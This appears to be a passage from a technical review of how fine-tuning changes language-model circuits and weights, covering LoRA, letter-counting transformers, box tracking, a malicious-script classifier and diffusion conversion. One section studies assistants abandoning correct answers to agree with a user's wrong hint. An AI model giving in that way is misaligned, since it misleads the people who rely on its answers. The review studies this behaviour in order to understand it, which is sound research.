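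A rank limit restricts how many independent connections an update can add to each matrix. An update of rank *r* can add to the output only along *r* directions, and it has no effect on inputs at right angles to all *r* of its input directions. Giving 1,000 people with unrelated vectors 1,000 unrelated new answers requires an update of rank 1,000. But if all 1,000 have moved to Japan, rank one is enough, because **a** can be the sum of their vectors and **b** the direction for Japan. A low-rank update can also do more than reweight existing features. In the example, changing *w* from (1, 0) to (1, 1) is a rank-one update, and it changes the feature.

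Updates in different layers can also work together. For two layers without a nonlinear function between them, the combined matrix after two rank-one updates is

(*W*₂ + **b**₂**a**₂ᵀ)(*W*₁ + **b**₁**a**₁ᵀ) = *W*₂*W*₁ + *W*₂**b**₁**a**₁ᵀ + **b**₂**a**₂ᵀ*W*₁ + (**a**₂ · **b**₁)**b**₂**a**₁ᵀ.

In the second term on the right, the original later layer processes a new signal from the first update. In the third, the second update reads a signal that the original earlier layer already produced. In the last term, the second update reads a signal that the first update writes, a route the base model did not have. The total change can have rank two, although each update has rank one. With nonlinear layers in between, the effect of one update can also depend on the rest of the input.

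Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove that, under a mild assumption, low-rank updates can turn any plain layered network without attention into any smaller one if the rank is high enough. The rank must be at least the larger network's width times the smaller network's depth, divided by the larger network's depth. For example, rank 40 is enough for a network 1,000 units wide and 50 layers deep to imitate any smaller two-layer network. For transformers, a rank of half the embedding size is enough to turn a model into any other of the same size. These results show that suitable updates exist, but don't guarantee that training finds them.

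Fine-tuning for common tasks needs very few adjustable numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, let training adjust only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random map converted into changes to all the model's weights. They looked for the shortest list that reached 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, it had 207 numbers for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 for a much larger set of question pairs. The required number fell as pretraining continued, and larger models tended to need fewer.

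Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret this as compression, where a better base model shortens the description that fine-tuning has to add. This supports the idea that fine-tuning mostly selects from existing abilities, at least on tasks with a handful of possible answers. Harder tasks needed more numbers, and a list of 10,000 unrelated new facts can't be compressed this way.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

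Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy while changing the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the two using singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Full fine-tuning made small changes to the strongest existing pieces. LoRA often added strong pieces unlike any in the base model, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. These appeared in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256 but were absent from a version trained on mathematics at rank 2,048.

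Intruder dimensions are new directions in the weights, but much of their strength did little for the new task. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 percent of its strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1 percent and shrank the damage to general language modelling by a third. Weakening original directions of similar strength made that damage worse. A new direction is therefore poor evidence by itself that the model has learned a new relation.

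LoRA usually does less damage to a model's other abilities than full fine-tuning does. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), after 20 billion tokens of further training on code, models trained with rank-256 LoRA scored 0.617 on tests of earlier abilities, while fully fine-tuned models scored 0.545. After training on mathematics, the gap almost disappeared. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, adding each LoRA update to the weights before the next task, intruder dimensions accumulated and the model lost earlier abilities faster than it did with full fine-tuning.

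*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. It compares ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate for each condition. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning, while lower ranks matched it until they ran out of capacity and then learned more slowly. Matching full fine-tuning required applying LoRA to the MLP layers, since LoRA on attention layers alone did worse even with about the same number of trainable parameters.

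In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a rank-one update matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to the algorithms it tested learning only about one bit from each attempt, because each attempt ends in a single reward. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits, while a rank-one update to Llama-3.1-8B has three million parameters.

A rank limit should matter most when a model has to learn many unrelated facts. *GRAFT* (2026) trains a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to find scientific papers by generating their identifiers, so the model must memorise the collection. Full fine-tuning found 32.2 percent of the relevant papers within the top 20 results. LoRA found 23.7 percent at rank 256, barely more than at rank 128. Part of the gap may be due to the learning rate, because *GRAFT* used a rate for LoRA only four times that of full fine-tuning,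 and Thinking Machines found that the best ratio is about ten.

### Heavily pretrained models and the limits of the theory

More pretraining usually gives a better base model, but it can make fine-tuning more harmful. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining and trained each to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens ended up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on standard benchmarks. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

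"Harder to fine-tune" here means more fragile. In small models that Springer and colleagues trained, random noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. Rofin and colleagues link this to sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. In SmolLM3-3B, fine-tuning rotated the hidden states by a constant amount across pretraining checkpoints until the developers began lowering the pretraining learning rate, and then the rotation grew quickly. The timing suggests that lowering the learning rate caused the increase, though the researchers say they can't establish this. Whatever the cause, long pretraining seems to make features easier to disturb.

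Springer and colleagues also analyse a simple two-layer linear network in which each feature's strength is the product of two weights, one in each layer. The gradient for either weight is proportional to the other, so if both are exactly zero after pretraining, fine-tuning cannot create the feature. If either is even slightly different from zero, fine-tuning can make the feature grow. LoRA depends on this, starting *B* at zero and *A* at random values so that the update is zero at first but can still grow.

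No general theorem could rule out new structure in full fine-tuning, because continuing to train a base model on trillions of tokens of new text would count as fine-tuning and would use the same update rule that built the model's structure. The results above set narrower limits. A short run with small steps and a low rank can make only limited changes to the weights. Training on data that the base model can already nearly fit tends to change its features little. The starting weights also determine which changes have a gradient toward them.

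## Fine-tuning that reuses what the base model already has

In several networks, researchers found that fine-tuning mostly reused computations the base model already performed. These include small transformers that count letters, a language model that tracks which object is in which box, assistants that give in to a user's wrong suggestion, and a classifier for malicious code. In most of these cases the base model could already do much of the task, which made reuse likely. The letter-counting experiments are the most informative because the researchers controlled what the base model had learned.

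### Capabilities and wrappers

To define a capability, Jain and colleagues split each input into data, such as a string of letters, and an identifier that specifies what to do with the data, such as an instruction to count the a's. A capability is a function from the data to the right answer. A model possesses it if, for every input with that identifier, a linear readout from at least one layer gives the right answer. A model that outputs the wrong count can therefore still possess the capability, for example if a linear readout from its third layer always gives the right count.

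Fine-tuning may teach a model a function that converts the result of an old capability into the answer for a new task. The old capability is strongly relevant to the task if this conversion works for every input the task can contain, and weakly relevant if it works only for the examples in the fine-tuning dataset. For example, if the task is to continue a film review in the same tone, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because they are common in hostile reviews but also occur in praise such as "definitely not bad". Researchers call the conversion a wrapper when it uses a weakly relevant capability, and they could often trace it to a few neurons or layers in the later half of the model.

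To test these ideas, they needed models whose capabilities they knew. They built some with Tracr, a library that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Their main program counted the a's in a string. They also trained transformers of about 3 million weights on strings from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that randomly expands symbols into longer strings. Special tokens in front of each string specified one of five tasks and a letter. One task was to count how often the letter occurred in the last 40 positions.

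The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count b's and planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data. In the grammar experiments, strings with the shortcut always had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a's, as before, and adding one. Only tests on strings without the shortcut can show whether a model is doing this or counting b's.

Some models did learn to rely on the shortcut. One base model had seen b's in only one of every thousand counting examples. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on data where the shortcut always held, it scored 100 percent on strings that contained the shortcut and 0 percent on strings that didn't. When the shortcut held in only 80 percent of the fine-tuning strings, the same model reached 86 percent on strings without it. Even a base model that counted b's with 99.9 percent accuracy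 fell to 3.6 percent on strings without the shortcut after the same fine-tuning on data where it always held.

### Evidence that the old count survives

If the fine-tuned model still counts a's and adjusts the result, removing the adjustment should bring the old answers back. Jain and colleagues used gradients to estimate which neurons' removal would most reduce the error in counting a's, then set those neurons to zero in a single step. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's accuracy on a's and lowered its accuracy on the new task. In the compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on a's by over 60 percent, but only if the fine-tuning data had contained the shortcut. Although the search for neurons used the right answers for the old task, setting a few neurons to zero is unlikely to have created an ability to count.

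Linear probes gave a similar result. In most settings, a probe trained on the hidden states of a given block recovered the number of a's about as well in the fine-tuned model as in the base model.

The third test was reverse fine-tuning, which trains the fine-tuned model on its original task again and measures how quickly the old behaviour returns. The control was a model that had learned to count b's in pretraining but had never counted a's. It took about 4,500 steps to count a's perfectly, and only at the higher of two learning rates. Models that had seen many b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had seen few needed about 3,000. The fine-tuned models were thus much faster than the control when the old capability was strongly relevant, but took only about a third fewer steps when it was weakly relevant.

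Recovery was about as fast when fine-tuning had worked directly against the old task. The researchers trained the model to give the number of b's when the prompt asked for the number of a's, and it still relearned to count a's faster than the control.

Another experiment recovered the old ability without any training after fine-tuning. In pretraining, the researchers gave the counting task three names, using the first with every letter and the other two only with a. They fine-tuned the model to count b's under the first name. It then failed to count a's when the prompt used that name, but counted them perfectly under either of the others, provided that b's had been common enough in pretraining. Fine-tuning had changed when the model used the old computation but had not broken it.

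### When the old ability gave way

These results don't hold at every learning rate or for every amount of pretraining. The table shows accuracy after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning to count b's, with no shortcut in the training or test strings. All the base models counted a's almost perfectly.

| b's in the counting examples of pretraining | Learning rate | b's before | b's after | a's after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
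| 0.1 percent | 10⁻⁶ | 27.1 | 51.8 | 29.0 |
| 0.1 percent | 10⁻⁵ | 27.1 | 99.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.1 percent | 10⁻⁴ | 27.1 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 30 percent | 10⁻⁶ | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 30 percent | 10⁻⁵ | 99.9 | 100 | 97.5 |
| 30 percent | 10⁻⁴ | 99.9 | 100 | 14.7 |

The old behaviour, counting a's, survived fine-tuning best where the base model could already do the new task, counting b's. Such a model had almost nothing to learn, and it kept its old behaviour unless the learning rate was high. In a model that had rarely seen b's, fine-tuning raised accuracy on b's from 27 percent to nearly 100, but the model stopped counting a's correctly. Longer pretraining also helped preserve the old behaviour. With b's in a tenth of the counting examples, the base model counted them correctly 16 percent of the time after 50,000 pretraining steps and 99.9 percent after 200,000. Fine-tuning at 10⁻⁵ then left accuracy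 on a's at 11 percent in the first model and 85 percent in the second.

The probes show less loss than accuracy on a's, which measures behaviour. They recovered the number of a's less well only when b's had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was the higher of the two tested, the condition where the model had the most to learn.

The compiled models' attention patterns show directly which letters they are counting. (These models used a different training algorithm, so their learning rates aren't comparable with those above.) At a rate of 10⁻³, the model kept attending to a's and counted b's correctly only 27 percent of the time. At 10⁻², it attended to both letters and reached 99 percent. At 10⁻¹, it reached 100 percent but lost its original attention pattern. Reverse fine-tuning at a lower rate did not restore the old ability, which makes this the study's clearest case of fine-tuning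 destroying a computation.

A second compiled program found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first block and reading off the fifth in its last. The researchers fine-tuned it to return a letter of a different rank. At the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, only the reading step changed, and the model was right on 91 percent of strings like those in its fine-tuning data. Rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻² damaged the sorting step, and accuracy was 29 and 53 percent. A rate of 10⁻¹ also damaged the sorting step, yet accuracy reached 99 percent, so the model had found some other way to answer. The researchers also tested strings where the fifth-largest letter and the new target stood a fixed distance apart in the alphabet, which the fine-tuning data did not include. On these, the model trained at 10⁻¹ scored 35 percent, while the one trained at 10⁻⁴, which had kept its sorting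 step, scored 83 percent. This is one small program, but it suggests that reusing what the base model already has can help a fine-tuned model generalise.

### Stories without twists

The counting models are far from ordinary language, and Tracr's hand-written weights are unlike anything training produces. Jain and colleagues therefore also trained 91-million-parameter language models on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story came with an instruction that listed features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a plot twist. They then tried to fine-tune away the ability to write twists, which the base model had by design.

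The researchers used three methods to fine-tune a model to stop writing twists. The first filtered all stories with twists out of the fine-tuning data. The second also relabelled stories with foreshadowing, so that the instruction asked for a twist. The third added a request for a twist to stories that had none, which trained the model to ignore the request. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on stories with twists and compared it with a control that had never seen a twist in pretraining. They used a GPT-3.5 classifier, which was 92 percent accurate on held-out stories, to detect twists in the output.

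| Fine-tuning to remove twists | At the start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher rate | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and relabelling, higher rate | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Filtering and ignored requests, higher rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering and ignored requests, lower rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

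*Percentage of generated stories with a twist during reverse fine-tuning.*

With filtering but no retraining, the model still wrote twists in 44 percent of its stories. The fairest comparison is between the control and the models trained to ignore requests, because they all began at 12 percent. After 30 steps, the control wrote twists in 31 percent of stories and the other models in 44 to 56 percent. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The percentages are noisy, and since nearly all of them are close to multiples of one sixteenth, each may be based on only about 16 stories.

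The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Probes could still detect from the hidden states whether a story had a twist, almost as well as in the base model, though they did a little worse after fine-tuning at the higher rate. These tests show that the ability was easy to recover after ordinary fine-tuning, but training designed for unlearning might damage it more.

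### Tracking which object is in which box

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* looked for reuse in a full-sized language model, Llama-7B, on a task that none of the fine-tuning targeted. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". Guessing one of the seven objects would be right 14 percent of the time, and Llama-7B scored 66 percent. Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on user conversations, scored 67 percent. Surprisingly, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B (with low-rank updates) and FLoat-7B (with full fine-tuning), reached 82 percent.

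To find the circuit, the researchers traced backwards from the answer. They first looked for the attention heads with the largest direct effect on the final prediction, then for the heads that most affected those, and so on. This gave 90 heads, which they cut to 72 by dropping those that contributed less than 1 percent to performance. The heads have four roles:

1. Five heads collect information about the part of the list where the box appears.
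2. Twenty heads, acting at the box's name in the question, work out the position of the right object.
3. Seven heads carry this position to the last token.
4. Forty heads use it to attend to the object and copy it into the answer.

The position heads carry the object's place in the list. To show this, the researchers took a prompt about the third of three boxes and copied the position heads' outputs into a second prompt, which asked about its own first box. The model then answered with the second prompt's third object. If the heads had carried an object's name, the model would have answered with an object from the first prompt.

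The researchers then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average value, so that those heads carried no information about the prompt. With only the circuit's 72 heads intact, Llama-7B kept its full accuracy of 66 percent. The same heads recovered 97 percent of Vicuna's accuracy and 89 and 88 percent of the two arithmetic models' accuracy. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. So the heads that perform the task in the base model also account for most of the accuracy after fine-tuning, but part of the arithmetic models' improvement comes from something else.

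Cross-model activation patching helps to locate that part. It works like ordinary activation patching, but copies activations between two models that process the same prompt. The researchers ran Goat-7B on a prompt, saved the outputs of one group of heads, and put them into Llama-7B at the same place. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned model, and patching the heads that carry the position also gave a large improvement. Both results held for FLoat-7B. Llama-7B could evidently use signals from the fine-tuned models, which suggests that fine-tuning had kept the format in which these heads pass on information. The better models seem to send a clearer position signal and use it better when they look up the object.

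Repeating the search in Goat-7B gave a larger circuit of 175 heads with the same four roles. It includes 54 of the base circuit's 72 heads in their original roles, counting a head once for each role it plays. The difference in size partly reflects how many heads the researchers chose to start with before pruning, which was 90 for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat-7B. The search itself sets no limit on this number.

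The extra heads are also useful in the base model. When the researchers kept only Goat's 175 heads active in Llama-7B, without changing its weights, accuracy rose from 66 to 77 percent, about two-thirds of the improvement from arithmetic training. The researchers suspect that some of the heads they switched off had been making the right answer less likely. If so, many of the heads that fine-tuning appears to add could already do the task, and fine-tuning may have worked partly by reducing interference.

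The study covers one task and three fine-tuned models. It does not analyze the MLP layers, which the researchers assumed were involved throughout. The base model, Llama-7B, already scored far above chance on the task. A task on which it scored at chance, 14 percent, would have been a harder test, because the model might have had no circuit for fine-tuning to keep.

### Giving in to a wrong hint

Chat assistants often abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". A common explanation is that human raters tend to like agreement, so training on their preferences teaches models to agree. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested in *Many Biases, One Circuit* whether this training creates the mechanism behind the habit or pretraining has already produced it.

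They used multiple-choice questions with four kinds of hint: a user's stated opinion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label. They collected the cases where a hint switched the model from the right answer to the hinted wrong one. For each attention head, they replaced its output at the last token with its output on the same question without the hint, and counted how many answers became right again. Finally, they patched the eight heads that restored the most right answers, all at once, on held-out cases.

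| Model | Heads patched | Changed answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 92 percent |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8 | 85 percent |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 69 percent |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8 | 44 percent |
| Gemma-2-2B, stated opinions only | 7 | 80 percent |

In the first three models, random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 percent. In Llama, a fifth of the held-out cases had also been used to choose the heads, so its figure may be slightly high. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect is spread over more heads, and even 16 reversed only 58 percent. When the researchers left out one kind of hint while choosing heads in Llama and Gemma-2-9B, the chosen heads still reversed 60 to 98 percent of the answers that the omitted kind had changed, so the sharing between kinds of hint is not an artefact of pooling them.

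To test whether later training had built this circuit, Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output weights of six of the main heads from the base model into a fine-tuned model. Query weights determine what a head looks for, and output weights determine what it adds to the hidden state. The fine-tuned model was the first stage of Tulu-3, an open assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, and had been trained on example answers. On a fixed set of questions, it chose the hinted answer 80 percent of the time before the copy and 81 to 82 percent after it. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100 percent to between 95 and 99 percent.

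To check whether this null result arose because copying weights never does much, the researchers copied weights in the other direction, from early layers of the Tulu-3 model into the base model. Copying the first 12 layers raised the base model's rate from 21 to 90 percent, and copying just the MLPs of the first two layers raised it to 57 percent. The difference therefore came largely from the layers that feed the heads. The null result covers only the weights of these heads, though, and does not rule out other changes that later training made elsewhere.

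### A habit that depends on the chat format

The chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, can hide this habit in base models. Four of the six base models rarely answered any question correctly in that format, so they had few right answers to lose. The Llama-3.1-8B base model never gave in to a hint there, while the assistant version did so 48 percent of the time. In plain text, where both kinds of model can answer, the Llama base model gave in 75 percent of the time and the assistant 58 percent. Fine-tuning significantly lowered the rate in four of the six pairs. It raised the rate in OLMo-2-7B from 33 to 43 percent, but that increase was not significant when the researchers scored the models' generated text.

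A little training brings the habit into the chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model with low-rank updates for only 50 steps on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. The model then chose the hinted answer on 86 to 94 percent of the fixed set, compared with 80 percent for the Tulu-3 model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of programming help produced rates of 81 to 91 percent. The eight heads found earlier in Meta's own assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reversed 54 to 73 percent of the changed answers after the general examples and 37 to 58 percent after the programming ones. Random sets of heads reversed at most 4 percent.

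These fine-tuned models were also less accurate without a hint, at least in this format. They answered 48 to 54 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 73 percent for the Tulu-3 model. Part of their high rate may therefore come from questions they could not have answered anyway.

Changing the prompt has part of the same effect without any training. Eight ordinary dialogue turns placed before the question raised the base model's rate from 22 to 69 percent. The format mattered. On 41 cases that the model answered correctly without a hint, it gave in on 46 percent after the dialogue turns and on none after the same text without the chat roles. One planned control failed. It used dialogues in which a user states a wrong fact, but the model then almost never gave either the right answer or the hinted one, so the test could not show whether the roles alone are enough.

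Adding a single vector to the base model's hidden state at the last token also worked. The vector was the average difference between the hidden states of the Tulu-3 model and the base model at layer 12. It raised the rate from 18 to 87 percent, above the Tulu-3 model's 78 percent on the same questions, while a random vector had no effect. But only 40 percent of the answers without hints were right, compared with 79 percent for the Tulu-3 model, so the vector reproduces the behavior better than the knowledge. Together, these results suggest that assistant training mainly changes whether the model treats a chat prompt as a question to answer, and that following hints comes with that change.

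### What the reinforcement learning stage changes

Models from Tulu-3 and another open family, OLMo-2, are available from each stage of fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues could therefore compare each model before and after its last stage, which is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured how much a hint raises the probability of the hinted option. This effect grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, significantly in 11, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. It did not change in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, but the last stage had changed that model's weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion version.

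To find what had changed inside the models, the researchers ran each version with the other's attention patterns (how much each head attends to each earlier token) in six middle layers, without changing its weights. These layers are just below those where heads attend most strongly to the hinted letter. For stated opinions, the swap moved the size of the effect 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other version's level. This held in both directions and in both families. However, the gap between the versions is small, about 7 percentage points on the main question sets, and each swap test used fewer than 60 questions.

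The researchers had decided in advance that the six layers must move the effect more than twice as far as any comparison set of layers. Tulu-3 failed this test because random sets that included layer 17, which holds an important head of the circuit, moved the effect 63 to 74 percent of the way. After seeing why the test had failed, the researchers planned a second round of controls that excluded layer 17, then ran it. All 20 random sets in each family moved the effect less than 30 percent of the way. On two new kinds of hint, the swap moved the effect 48 to 78 percent in the three cases with a measurable gap, but one random set in Tulu-3 reached 47 percent, which again broke a rule set in advance.

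The study lists 13 rules, set in advance, that its results did not meet. Another of these failures directly concerns the circuit. The researchers scaled only the letter-reading heads' attention to the hint, to match the other version's level. Tulu-3's behaviour did not move towards the other version's at all, and OLMo-2's moved less than halfway. The last stage therefore does more than strengthen those heads, and much of the change is in the layers below them.

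Those layers already had this role after pretraining. In the Llama base model, multiplying the middle layers' attention to the hint by factors from zero to four raised the hint's effect at every step, from 5 to 23 percentage points. OLMo-2 showed the same rise except at the last step. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened something the base model could already do. The circuit matters much less outside multiple choice. On open-ended trivia questions, patching it reversed 16 percent of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7 percent in Llama, which was barely more than patching random heads did.

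Here, as in the box experiment, the base models could already do what the researchers were tracing. In plain text, the six base models gave in on 25 to 75 percent of the matched questions. This is strong evidence that later training did not create the habit, but we can learn little from it about abilities that base models lack.

### A classifier for malicious scripts

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct combines what its base model already had with new learning. Its developers continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity text and then trained it to follow instructions. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared how this model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decide whether a script is malicious. He used scripts in PowerShell, a language that system administrators use, and matched malicious ones with harmless ones that contained the same suspicious commands.

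Foundation-Sec and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both rely on the same attention head in the first layer and on a group of heads in layer 12. In Foundation-Sec, patching this route on 293 pairs removed about 77 percent of the average margin in favour of "malicious" and changed the verdict on 87 pairs. The strongest head in layer 12 differs between the models, and the effect is spread over more heads in Llama, so specialised training seems to have concentrated an existing route. Because each model had its own further training after the shared base model, the comparison can't show exactly what the base model did, but a route that both models share probably came from it.

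Llama already classified 95.3 percent of a matched set of scripts correctly, and Foundation-Sec classified all of them correctly, so here too fine-tuning had little room to add a new ability. But when Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts without changing their behaviour, Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 rewritten versions, while Llama missed none. In the missed cases he traced, fine-tuning had preserved the attention route but changed the computation that used its output. The inherited heads still registered evidence that the script was malicious, but MLP layers before layer 13 reversed its effect on the verdict. He attributes the reversal to associations Foundation-Sec had learned between the usual forms of certain commands and the verdict "malicious".

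## Fine-tuning that adds circuits or features

The base models in the previous section could already do most of what the researchers traced, so fine-tuning had little to add. To test cases where it had more to add, Wang and colleagues chose five kinds of mathematical problem on which their base models did badly.

### Tasks the base model does badly

The table shows the accuracy of their models before and after fine-tuning, as percentages of problems that the models had not trained on.

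| Task | Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting numbers up to 300 | 18.3 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| Multiplying and dividing | 39.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Least common multiple of two numbers | 18.8 | 91.4 | 92.8 |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0 | 100 | 98.6 |

Wang and colleagues searched for circuits at the start of fine-tuning and at ten later checkpoints, mainly in Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. They chose each circuit's edges by estimating how much the output would change if an edge carried its signal from a corrupted problem, such as one with the plus turned into a minus. At every checkpoint, the circuit's output matched the full model's fairly closely, scoring above 77 percent on their measure. In the base model, the circuit therefore mostly reproduced wrong answers.

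They then counted how many components and edges entered or left the circuit between checkpoints, as a share of the number at the start. On the three tasks they charted, this comparison produced the two-to-threefold gap between edges and components. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, new components appeared in the middle and later layers, and the early layers barely changed. The changes shrank as accuracy levelled off.

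Part of this gap arises because a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does, so edges would change faster than components even if the changes were arbitrary. A better reason to take the changed edges seriously is that using them to choose which layers get larger updates improved training. Wang and colleagues gave low-rank updates of rank 32 to the five layers with the most edge changes and rank 8 to the others. Accuracy on addition and subtraction reached 82.7 percent, compared with 77.5 percent when they picked the five layers at random, and accuracy on sequences reached 92.2 percent, compared with 81.7 percent.

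Earlier circuit studies found that fine-tuned models mostly used the same components for the same functions as before. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in their results to their choice of tasks that the base model did badly.

### Circuits that move on familiar tasks

Poor starting accuracy may not fully explain why fine-tuning changes circuits. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits through fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, including on tasks the models had already mastered. One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, which the base model got right more than 85 percent of the time. Fine-tuning still replaced many of the important components, and this also happened in tests where the model started at 100 percent accuracy. Circuits changed more on tasks the models had not mastered.

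Chen and colleagues add up how much every edge's causal effect changes, rather than counting the edges that cross a cutoff. By this measure, the attention parts of a circuit changed much more than the MLP parts on every task. They suggest that attention holds skills, such as copying a repeated pattern, which change easily, while MLPs hold factual knowledge, which is harder to change because it is spread over many more weights.

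A circuit can change without the model acquiring a new one, because fine-tuning may make the model rely more on one existing route and less on another. Chen and colleagues also treat each weight matrix inside an attention head as a separate component, so their circuits can change in more ways than circuits made of whole heads.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tested whether a circuit found before fine-tuning predicts the one found afterwards. They ranked the parts of Mistral-7B by their causal effect on four simple tasks, before and after full fine-tuning. Only 18 to 26 percent of the top 50 parts in the fine-tuned model were in the top 50 before. The researchers also tried to forecast the top 50 by training briefly on 1 percent of the data with a tiny learning rate, then extrapolating the effect of continuing in that direction. This forecast did better, matching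 28 to 36 percent, but still missed most of the parts. The comparison would be more informative with a baseline for how much two fine-tuned models differ when only their random seeds differ.

They also restricted training to the highest-ranked fifth of the model's individual weights. On arithmetic, accuracy was 56 percent when they ranked the weights using the base model, 44 percent when they chose weights at random, and 99 percent when they chose them by forecast. The base model's ranking was therefore a poor guide to where learning would occur. However, training all the weights gave only 16 percent in the same table, so the training settings seem to favour restricted updates.

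### Converting a model to masked diffusion

The largest reorganisation comes from further training that converts an ordinary language model into a masked diffusion model. An ordinary model writes from left to right, and each token can draw only on earlier ones. A masked diffusion model starts from a text with blanks and fills them in over several steps, drawing on the text on both sides. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares Qwen2.5-7B with its converted version, Dream, and Llama-2-7B with its converted version, DiffuLLaMA.

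The study uses four tasks. A model can solve two of them, indirect object identification and naming a year later than a given one, from the text so far. The other two require attention to the whole text. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, and in infilling, it supplies a missing passage that fits the text before and after it. For each task, the researchers took 500 examples that both versions got right and kept each version's 1,000 most important edges. Overlap is the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in at least one, and depth is the circuit's average layer, weighted by importance.

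| Task | Models | Edge overlap | Depth before | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
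| Infilling | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.008 means that only about 16 of the 1,000 edges are the same. Depth separates the two kinds of task better than overlap does. On Countdown and infilling, the important computation moved to the first few layers in both pairs. Overlap does not separate the tasks cleanly, since the Qwen pair shares more edges on infilling than on indirect objects.

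Removal tests support both claims. When the researchers disabled the edges that Qwen and Dream share on the indirect-object task, accuracy fell to 28 percent, while disabling equally many unshared edges left it at 92 percent. Disabling the new early-layer structures reduced Countdown performance much more than disabling random or later ones. Dream solved 48 percent of Countdown problems, twice as many as Qwen.

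This is good evidence that further training can build a different mechanism when the old one suits the task poorly. It is weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because conversion lets tokens use information from later tokens, which the base model's design prevented. Conversion also changes both the training objective and the data, and the study does not separate their effects.

### Dictionaries of features

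Circuits show which components matter, but a component can keep its place while the information it carries changes. To study the information itself, researchers use sparse autoencoders. A hidden state in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, has 1,152 numbers, and models seem to represent many more properties than that by letting the directions for different properties overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state **h** as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

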